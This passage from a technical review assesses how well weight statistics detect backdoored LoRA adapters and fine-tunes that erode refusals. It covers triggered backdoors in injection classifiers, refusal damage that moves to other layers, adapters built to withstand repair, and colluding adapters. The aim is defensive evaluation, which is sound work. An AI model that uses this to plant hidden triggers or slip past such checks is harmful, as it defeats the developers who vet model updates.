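This is the root-mean-square change per weight. Other statistics describe the spectrum, meaning how the update divides its strength among its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ. Spectral entropy first turns them into shares, pⱼ = σⱼ/Σσ, and then computes

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The participation ratio is commonly defined as (Σσⱼ²)²/Σσⱼ⁴, the same effective number of directions that sets the chance level of Safe LoRA's score. Here are two rank-4 updates of the same size, one with an even spectrum and one with a concentrated spectrum:

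| Statistic | Singular values 5, 5, 5, 5 | Singular values 9, 3, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 10 | 10 |
| Normalised norm, 4096 × 4096 matrix | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| Share of the largest singular value | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The norm can't distinguish the two updates, but the other statistics can. However, their maximum values depend on the rank r. Entropy can't exceed ln r, which is 2.08 at rank 8 and 3.47 at rank 32, and the participation ratio can't exceed r. Dividing entropy by ln r and the participation ratio by r gives both a maximum of 1 at every rank, but harmless adapters of different ranks may still get different scores.

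### How well the norm separates backdoored adapters

Lelle trained adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections (text meant to override a model's instructions). Some had a backdoor that made them classify an injection as harmless when it came with a trigger phrase. Lelle computed the normalised norm of every adapted matrix (196 per adapter for the Qwen models and 112 for Llama) and tested 19 summary statistics.

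The standard deviation of these norms, which measures how unevenly an adapter changes the model's matrices, performed best on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main test model. Lelle reports the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

| Base model | Rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC, standard deviation of norms | AUC, mean norm |
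|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16 | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The separation among the 34 rank-16 adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B is unlikely to be luck. If the scores were unrelated to backdoors, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest scores about one time in 46,000. The true odds are somewhat less extreme, because Lelle tried 19 statistics and the adapters share random seeds. The Llama result is much weaker evidence. With three adapters on each side, the corresponding chance is one in 20 for each statistic.

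The cut-off is far less certain than the separation. The clean scores ran from 1.024 to 1.052 and the backdoored ones from 1.062 to 1.119, in units of 10⁻⁴. Lelle describes the gap as about ten times the spread of the clean scores, but by these figures it is about a third of that spread. Lelle sets the cut-off at the highest of the four clean scores. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it, so zero false positives in this sample is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 20%.

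On Qwen2.5-7B, the best statistic caught only nine of the 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. The random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of its training data, affected the scores more than the backdoor did. The average shift due to a backdoor was 4.2 times the standard deviation of the clean scores on the smaller model, but 0.26 times on the larger. More clean adapters would give a better estimate of the variation in clean scores but wouldn't reduce it. Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with clean adapters trained on the same model with several seeds.

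The normalisation corrects only for matrix size. In these results, the clean adapters still scored about 40% lower on the 7B model than on the 1.5B one. Lelle tentatively suggests that the larger model was already closer to being able to do the task, so its weights needed to change less.

Rank caused a similar problem. Lelle applied the rank-16 cut-off to other adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the cut-off flagged none of the six at rank 8 and all six at rank 32, including the clean ones. A developer can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a cut-off for that rank, but has to train clean adapters to set that cut-off.

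Part of the rank effect may come from the α/r multiplier that LoRA software applies to BA. Lelle's formula omits it, and α was 16 at every rank. Typical clean scores were about 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 (again in units of 10⁻⁴) at ranks 8, 16 and 32. If the code also omits the multiplier, including it would change these scores to about 1.6, 1.0 and 0.6, which reverses their order. The scores would still differ across ranks, but they would measure the update actually applied to the model.

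The statistic may not be specific to backdoors. Every backdoored adapter had to learn an extra rule on top of the classification task, and learning any extra rule might enlarge the update. A useful control would be to train clean adapters to respond to a particular phrase with a harmless behavior. If their scores rose just as much, the statistic would be detecting additional learning.

Lelle also built a behavioural test, which puts various phrases in front of prompts and checks whether any of them changes the adapter's answers. The same cut-off worked on all three base models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the behavioural test missed six backdoored adapters when none of its phrases resembled the trigger, and the norm statistic caught all six. On the 7B model, the norm statistic added nothing to the behavioural test. Lelle therefore recommends the behavioural test as the more portable one.

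### A trained classifier over several statistics

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combine five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the Frobenius norm, the spectral entropy and the kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme entries stand out from the rest. They train a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these 20 numbers into a probability.

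They trained a separate classifier for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model. Each classifier correctly labelled all 100 of its test adapters, 50 clean and 50 backdoored. Because each test included only 50 clean adapters, a classifier's actual false positive rate could still be as high as 5.8% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which is a lot for a public hub where most adapters are clean.

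The test adapters were trained with new random seeds, but their clean datasets, triggers and proportions of poisoned data had all appeared in the classifier's training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the classifier would handle a clean adapter for an unfamiliar task, or an unfamiliar kind of backdoor. Lelle's change of rank is closer to a test on an unseen training setup, and the fixed cut-off failed in that case.

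The two studies disagree about which statistics matter. In Lelle's study, norms did best, and the spectral statistics were weaker, with AUCs of 0.81 for average entropy and 0.78 for the participation ratio. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse. Used alone, the Frobenius norm had an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for entropy, and kurtosis reached 0.98 on Llama.

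The choice of clean adapters could explain this. Lelle's all did the same task, so a backdoor that enlarged the update by 1% or 2% could stand out. The clean adapters in the other study came from eight datasets, including programming, mathematics and film reviews, and update size probably differs far more between such tasks than between clean and backdoored adapters for the same task. That mix is closer to what a public hub contains. Normalisation can't explain the difference. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compare each matrix only with the same matrix in other adapters, so dividing by √(d_in × d_out) would rescale all the compared norms equally.

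They also varied the adapter's layer and rank. Their separability score averages four measures, each rescaled from 0 to 1 over the settings they tried, so it ranks the settings and is not an accuracy:

| Layer | Rank | Separability score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 16 | 0.79 |
| 27 | 16 | 0.74 |
| 21 | 8 | 0.61 |
| 21 | 32 | 0.75 |

Layer position mattered much more than rank. Scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.79 across these layers. At layer 21, they were 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32, with a peak of 0.79 in between. The main experiments all use layer 21, so their perfect accuracy may not carry over to adapters that change only early layers. The sweep measures how separable the adapters are at each setting, not whether one cut-off works across settings, so rank may matter more than the table suggests for a classifier already trained at rank 16.

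For some backdoors, the strongest direction of the update revealed the planted response. For one matrix in Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues converted this direction into a ranked list of words. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the planted word had an average rank of about 5. At 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20, so a list with no suspicious words does not rule out a backdoor.

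Both studies assume an attacker who doesn't try to evade the detector. Neither measures refusals, and an adapter with no trigger could still stop the model from refusing harmful requests.

### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues designed their Overlap Score to predict the loss of refusals. It measures how far an update moves the model along the directions that most affect its safe answers. They find these directions from the aligned model using Fisher information, so they don't need to subtract an unaligned version from it.

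For each safe answer, let g be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights in one matrix. A large entry in g means that a small change to that weight would make the answer noticeably more or less likely. The Fisher matrix F is the average of ggᵀ over many answers. For a small update Δ, the expected loss of safe behaviour is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, provided that the model was already at its best before fine-tuning. Because F is an average of ggᵀ, we can also write

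ΔᵀFΔ = average of (g · Δ)²

Suppose a matrix has only two weights, and two safe answers have gradients (3, 0) and (1, 1). An update of (0.1, 0) has dot products of 0.3 and 0.1 with these gradients, so its score is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. An update of (0, 0.1) has the same length but dot products of 0 and 0.1, so its score is 0.005. The first update is ten times as risky by this measure because it changes the weight that matters more to the safe answers.

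For a weight matrix in a real model, F would have as many rows as the matrix has entries. Springer and colleagues therefore multiply every gradient and update by a random matrix that reduces it to 4,096 numbers (a random projection). They estimate F from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset. Computing F requires running the aligned model, but scoring another fine-tune afterwards requires only its weights.

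They tested the score on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, each fine-tuned on seven datasets with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
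| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Financial advice that is too risky | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Medical advice that is wrong | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The selected Alpaca examples have harmless content, but their gradients resemble those of harmful data. With full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was clearly higher for the financial, medical and openly harmful datasets than for the first three. This is encouraging because the score used neither the 520 test requests nor the fine-tuned models' answers. The paper charts the comparison but does not report a correlation between overlap and harmfulness.

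The exception was the selected Alpaca set, which raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 under full fine-tuning, although its Overlap Score wasn't clearly different from those of the harmless datasets. This miss is serious because developers could notice bad medical advice by reading the training data, but they need a weight check to catch ordinary-looking instructions that damage refusals. The mathematics examples were also a problem, because they raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.86 for bad medical advice, although their overlap was much lower.

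Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection could have hidden the effect of the selected Alpaca examples. For two unrelated vectors with as many entries as a 3072 × 3072 matrix, projection to 4,096 numbers increases the typical magnitude of their cosine about 50 times, from about 0.0003 to about 0.016. The score squares each dot product, so these errors don't cancel. They add an amount proportional to the squared length of the update, so a large update could get a high score without favouring the sensitive directions.

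Ranking the fine-tunes by ‖ΔW‖² alone would show how much the Fisher matrix contributes. Computing g · Δ exactly for each of the 100 gradients in turn and averaging the squares would avoid the projection. The projection saves work mainly when a developer wants to store F and reuse it for many updates.

For LoRA, the Overlap Score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Llama's harmfulness under LoRA ranged from 1.10 to 4.89, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the result. Springer and colleagues propose that LoRA adds strong new directions, which other researchers call intruder dimensions, and that these make a Fisher matrix from the original model less reliable. They also suspect that curvature in the fine-tuning objective, which the score ignores, matters more for LoRA. They tested neither explanation. Computing the score without the projection would be an easy first step that would show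 whether noise is the cause before anyone attempts the much harder curvature calculation.

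## When a weight score fails to track safety

Any score that compares an update with an aligned reference assumes that moving the weights along certain identifiable directions changes how safely the model behaves, while moving them along other directions leaves its safety mostly intact. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA also assume that subtracting a base model's weights from an aligned model's reveals the right directions, although Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call the resulting subspace "only a proxy" that may be noisy or incomplete. Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether safety has directions of its own.

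### Evidence for separate safety directions

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, once with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and once with LoRA. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, fell from 18.3% to 0.05% with full fine-tuning and to 0.45% with LoRA. But full fine-tuning also cut the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 54.5% to 9.3%, while LoRA left it at 53.5%.

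To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues took the SVD of each original weight matrix W₀ and of its update ΔW, and kept the eight strongest input directions from each. They computed the 64 cosines between the two sets and used the largest as the similarity. For the five matrices with the highest similarities, the value was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one the model's existing abilities use.

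A similarity below 0.1 is close to chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of 64 cosines between random directions is about 0.04, and the largest across all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter model is about 0.06. With LoRA, a low similarity is likely regardless of the training data, because an adapter's input directions often stay close to their random initialization. The result may therefore reflect how LoRA works more than how models represent safety.

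The comparison between subjects is better evidence because it uses LoRA throughout. Adapters trained on 4,000 finance or programming examples were more similar to W₀ than the safety adapter was, and they damaged general abilities more. However, any training that moves A further from its random start could also raise the similarity, so comparing adapters whose A matrices had moved equally far would help.

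### Evidence that safety shares its directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the alignment directions by projecting other updates onto them. They fine-tuned aligned models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They then took the k strongest output directions of the alignment update (aligned minus base) and measured the share of each new update that lay within them:

‖PₖΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

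Here Pₖ is the projection onto the k directions. These directions held about the same share of the harmful update as of the mathematics update, and in both cases the share rose in proportion to k. Randomly chosen directions held about the same share too. If the original directions were specific to safety, they should have held a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematics update.

The alignment directions did affect behaviour differently from random ones. When Ponkshe and colleagues added only the projected part of an update back to the model, the strongest alignment directions preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness learned in fine-tuning than an equal number of random directions did. They conclude that the model is sensitive to any change along these directions.

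In models fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, deleting the alignment directions from the update reduced harmfulness but also lowered mathematics accuracy.

The differences between alignment directions and random ones are often small. For Qwen-2.5-3B trained on the mixture, keeping the strongest half of the alignment directions gave 65% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.69 out of 5. Keeping half the directions of a random matrix gave 64% and 1.57. Such small differences support the claim that the alignment directions don't isolate safety, but are weaker evidence that the directions amplify harmful and useful behaviour equally.

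### Whether the two results conflict

Both measurements can be right because they compare different things. Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare updates with each other. Suppose the original weights respond mainly to one input direction, and safety training and mathematics training both change the response to a second, perpendicular direction. The safety update would then be perpendicular to the original weights but overlap completely with the mathematics update.

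Mou and colleagues show that developers can add refusals without much damage to a model's other abilities, which is useful for alignment. But a detector works only if later weight changes along the same directions affect safety and little else, and their experiments don't test this. Using their LoRA safety adapter as the reference in the projection experiment would test it.

The result from Ponkshe and colleagues matters more for weight scores, and it most undermines those that ignore sign, such as subspace overlap and Safe LoRA's score. A signed measure might still work. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly, and projected its movement onto a "safety" direction and a "danger" direction. The model's safety held up under moderate drift, then fell sharply once it had drifted far enough in the danger direction. Even with a signed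 score, then, equal increases would correspond to very different losses of safety.

### Small edits that matter and large ones that don't

A small change to a model's weights can stop it from refusing harmful requests. In 2024, Wei and colleagues looked for the individual weights that safe behaviour depends on. According to a summary by Springer and colleagues, changing a specific 3% of the weights caused safety to collapse, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect. If the weights in both groups are of similar size, setting either group to zero moves the model the same Euclidean distance, about 17% of the length of the full weight vector, so the distance cannot be used to tell which model is unsafe.

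Springer and colleagues also predict that distance and damage grow at different rates. Under their idealised conditions, movement into the safety-sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the resulting loss of safety with the fourth power. Total distance at first grows only in proportion to time. Doubling a short training run would therefore double the distance and multiply this loss by 16.

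Two harmful fine-tunes can also change the weights by very different amounts but have almost the same effect on refusals. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways, each with 100 harmful examples. One set of updates had an average length of about 0.61 per matrix and another about 0.23, but both left the model refusing at most 2% of harmful requests.

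Large changes can also be harmless, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show it. Each unit computes a weighted sum of two inputs and passes it on if it is positive. The output is a weighted sum of the two units, and the network "refuses" when the output is negative. The table gives the original network and two altered versions, with distance and cosine computed over all six weights:

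| Network | Weights into unit 1 | Weights into unit 2 | Weights to the output | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −2) | 0 | 1 |
| Units swapped | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (−2, 1) | 6.16 | −0.27 |
| One weight edited | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1.4) | 0.6 | 0.99 |

For the input (1, 2), the original units have values of 3 and 2, so the output is 3 − 4 = −1 and the network refuses. After the swap, the units have values of 2 and 3, and the output is still −4 + 3 = −1. The swapped network gives the same output as the original for every input. In the edited network, the output is 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, so the network no longer refuses. Distance and cosine similarity both rate the edited network as closer to the original than the swapped network, even though only the edited network behaves differently.

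Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't swap units, so the example matters mainly for separately trained models and deliberately disguised copies. In a more typical case, Mou and colleagues found that LoRA updates were longer than full fine-tuning updates in most layers, even though LoRA preserved general abilities much better.

### Damage that moves to other layers

Some researchers try to protect or monitor only the layers that seem responsible for refusal. Lee and colleagues tested this on six aligned models from four families. They removed each model's refusals by fine-tuning, then ran the damaged model alongside the original, replacing its activations at one layer with the original's at every step of the answer. Refusal returned once the replaced layer was deep enough, around layer 15 to 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

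Protecting the layers up to the depth at which refusal returned in the replacement test did not preserve refusal. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples. The model's refusal rate fell from at least 92% to at most 1%, as it had without the freeze. When they repeated the replacement test, refusal returned at layer 27 or 28 instead. Freezing also failed in the other five models.

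Layers 0 to 17 were frozen, so their ΔW is exactly zero, and a weight score computed only on them would have shown no change. Fine-tuning can disrupt refusal elsewhere in the model even if researchers have correctly found where the model computes it.

Freezing preserved most of Llama's refusals with five or ten harmful examples, but not with 25. It also reduced the share of answers that a separate safety classifier judged unsafe, even when explicit refusals had disappeared. Freezing may therefore help a developer whose data accidentally contain a little harmful material.

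### What sequential fine-tuning did to the scores

Developers often fine-tune the same model several times. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three harmless tasks in succession: generating code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They trained a rank-16 adapter for each task and merged it into the weights before starting the next. Averaged over all six task orders, the attack success rate on 240 HarmBench requests rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

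A task's effect depended on which tasks came before it. Training on science questions raised Llama's ASR by about 5 percentage points when they came first, but by 13 and 22 points in the two orders where they came last. A threshold calibrated on single fine-tunes might therefore underestimate the risk from the same data when it is used later in a sequence.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then used activations, rather than weight distances, to examine whether the geometry of refusal tracks behaviour. For each model, they computed a "refusal direction" by averaging the activations at one layer over 112 harmful prompts and subtracting the average over 112 harmless ones. The cosine between this direction and the original model's measures how far fine-tuning has rotated it.

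They compared plain fine-tuning with three methods that mix 500 extra examples into each task. One trains the model on supplied refusals and helpful answers. Another, called distillation, trains it to reproduce the original model's output scores on the same examples, and the last method does both. These are averages over three task orders:

| Training | Mistral, cosine | Mistral, ASR | Llama, cosine | Llama, ASR |
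|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 1.000 | 5.8% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Supplied answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

The cosine didn't predict which models were safer. In Mistral, the models with the highest and lowest attack success rates had the two lowest cosines. A high cosine mostly meant that the model still resembled the original, which doesn't indicate safety when the original answers more than half of all harmful requests. The length of the refusal direction was no better at ranking the models by safety.

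A further test suggests one reason for this. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado deleted each Llama model's own refusal direction from its activations, refusals fell by 71% in the distilled model but by only 6% in the model trained on supplied answers. The second model's refusals mostly did not depend on the direction the researchers were tracking. They may depend on a different direction or layer, or on several directions together.

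They also applied Safe LoRA to the task-only adapters. At a threshold of 0.5, it lowered Llama's average ASR from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised Mistral's from 69.6% to 72.4%. For one Mistral task order, they tried other thresholds:

| Safe LoRA threshold | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.5% |
| 0.3 | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% |
| 1.0 | 50.4% |
| Original model, for comparison | 52.1% |

No cosine exceeds 1, so a threshold of 1.0 replaces every update. Safe LoRA restored Mistral's original ASR only at this threshold, where the score no longer determines which updates are replaced. This fits the method's algebra, in which replacing an update nearly deletes it. With 240 requests, the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, so the differences among the three lower thresholds mean little. The sweep also covers only one order and one random seed, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't measure how well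 the repaired models performed their tasks.

Replacing only the ten matrices with the lowest scores barely helped Llama, whose attack success rate was 36.5%, and left Mistral's at 74.7%. Weight scores can also miss harm that no single adapter contains. Ding (2026) found in *Colluding LoRA* that Safe LoRA's score did not clearly separate harmless adapters from those designed to be harmful only in combination.

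### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate score can produce mostly false alarms if unsafe adapters are rare. Suppose that 1% of the adapters on a public hub are unsafe, and that a score flags 95% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 adapters:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

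Only 95 of the 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct. That share would rise to 68% if 10% of the adapters were unsafe, and fall to about 2% if 0.1% were. Experiments that use equal numbers of safe and unsafe adapters therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be on a hub.

For half of its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 1%, the hub would need to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%. Researchers would need to test about 300 safe adapters, even if none of them raised a false alarm, to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

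A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the hub ran such a behavioural test, with the same error rates, on the 590 flagged adapters, it would flag about 90 unsafe adapters and 25 safe ones, so 78% of its flags would be right. The hub would run the slower test on only 6% of its adapters, but the two tests together would miss about ten of the 100 unsafe ones.

### Designing an adequate validation

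Researchers should choose the threshold on one group of models and test it on others that differ in training recipe as well as data. Results can easily depend on the recipe, as Lee and colleagues found when they repaired harmful fine-tunes by deleting the two strongest singular directions from each update. The repair brought refusal back to between 76% and 100% on four models, using adapters that changed only the attention matrices and were trained for three passes over the data. On Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate with this recipe. It recovered 74% when the adapter also covered the feed-forward matrices, and 35% when training ran for eight passes.

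Lee and colleagues also tried to use the spectrum of the update to predict when the repair would fail. They set a cut-off that allowed 5% false alarms on 75 harmless fine-tunes of the same model, but it caught only three of 14 failures. Ten of the 11 missed failures came from ordinary changes to training, not from attempts to evade detection. Calibrating on harmless adapters controls the false-alarm rate, but researchers still need a varied set of harmful adapters to measure how many the score catches.

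Harmful and harmless updates in the test should also have similar lengths. Otherwise, a score that appears to detect harm may only be detecting larger weight changes. *Safety Anchor* (2026) trains one model on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on distance from the safe model, and another on 500 film reviews with no penalty. By adjusting the penalty, researchers could produce harmful and harmless models at the same distance from the safe model and check whether the score still tells them apart.

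The matching control for a repair shrinks the update to the same length as the repair does, but keeps its direction. Lee and colleagues ran this control for a projection similar to Safe LoRA's. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the projection restored refusal better than plain shrinkage, which is evidence that direction matters in that case. The two methods did equally well on fine-tunes designed to resist repair.

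To test whether a method finds the layers responsible for safety, researchers need to compare those layers with the same number chosen at random or from another part of the model. The SPLoRA experiments lack this control. Lee and colleagues included a version of it when they froze the "safety layers" that earlier researchers had reported for four models. After training on harmful data, the models refused at most 19% of harmful requests, and Lee and colleagues could not distinguish the result for any of the four from that of freezing an equal number of layers elsewhere.

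Every condition needs several random seeds. In Lelle's tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the seed changed the score more than the backdoor did. Adapters that share a base model, dataset or seed aren't independent, so averaging results within each base model before comparing models is safer than treating 100 related adapters as 100 separate pieces of evidence.

The behavioural tests need to check for more than refusal phrases. Lee and colleagues compared phrase matching with Llama-Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, on over 91,000 answers to harmful requests. The two methods disagreed on about a tenth of the answers, and in 92% of those cases the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama-Guard classified it as safe. A study that counted these answers as successful attacks would be validating its weight score against inaccurate safety labels.

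Researchers should also check that the model still answers harmless requests. After one repair in Lee and colleagues' study, the model refused 98% of harmful requests but also 66% of harmless ones. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequential experiments, Safe LoRA lowered Llama's ASR, but refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. If researchers tested only harmful requests, both results would look like clear improvements.

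If the score is meant to catch deliberate tampering, the test set should include adapters made by people who know how the score works. Lee and colleagues trained an adapter specifically to withstand their two-direction repair, and the repair recovered none of Llama's refusals. A public hub needs this test, but a company checking its own fine-tunes for accidental damage can reasonably skip it.
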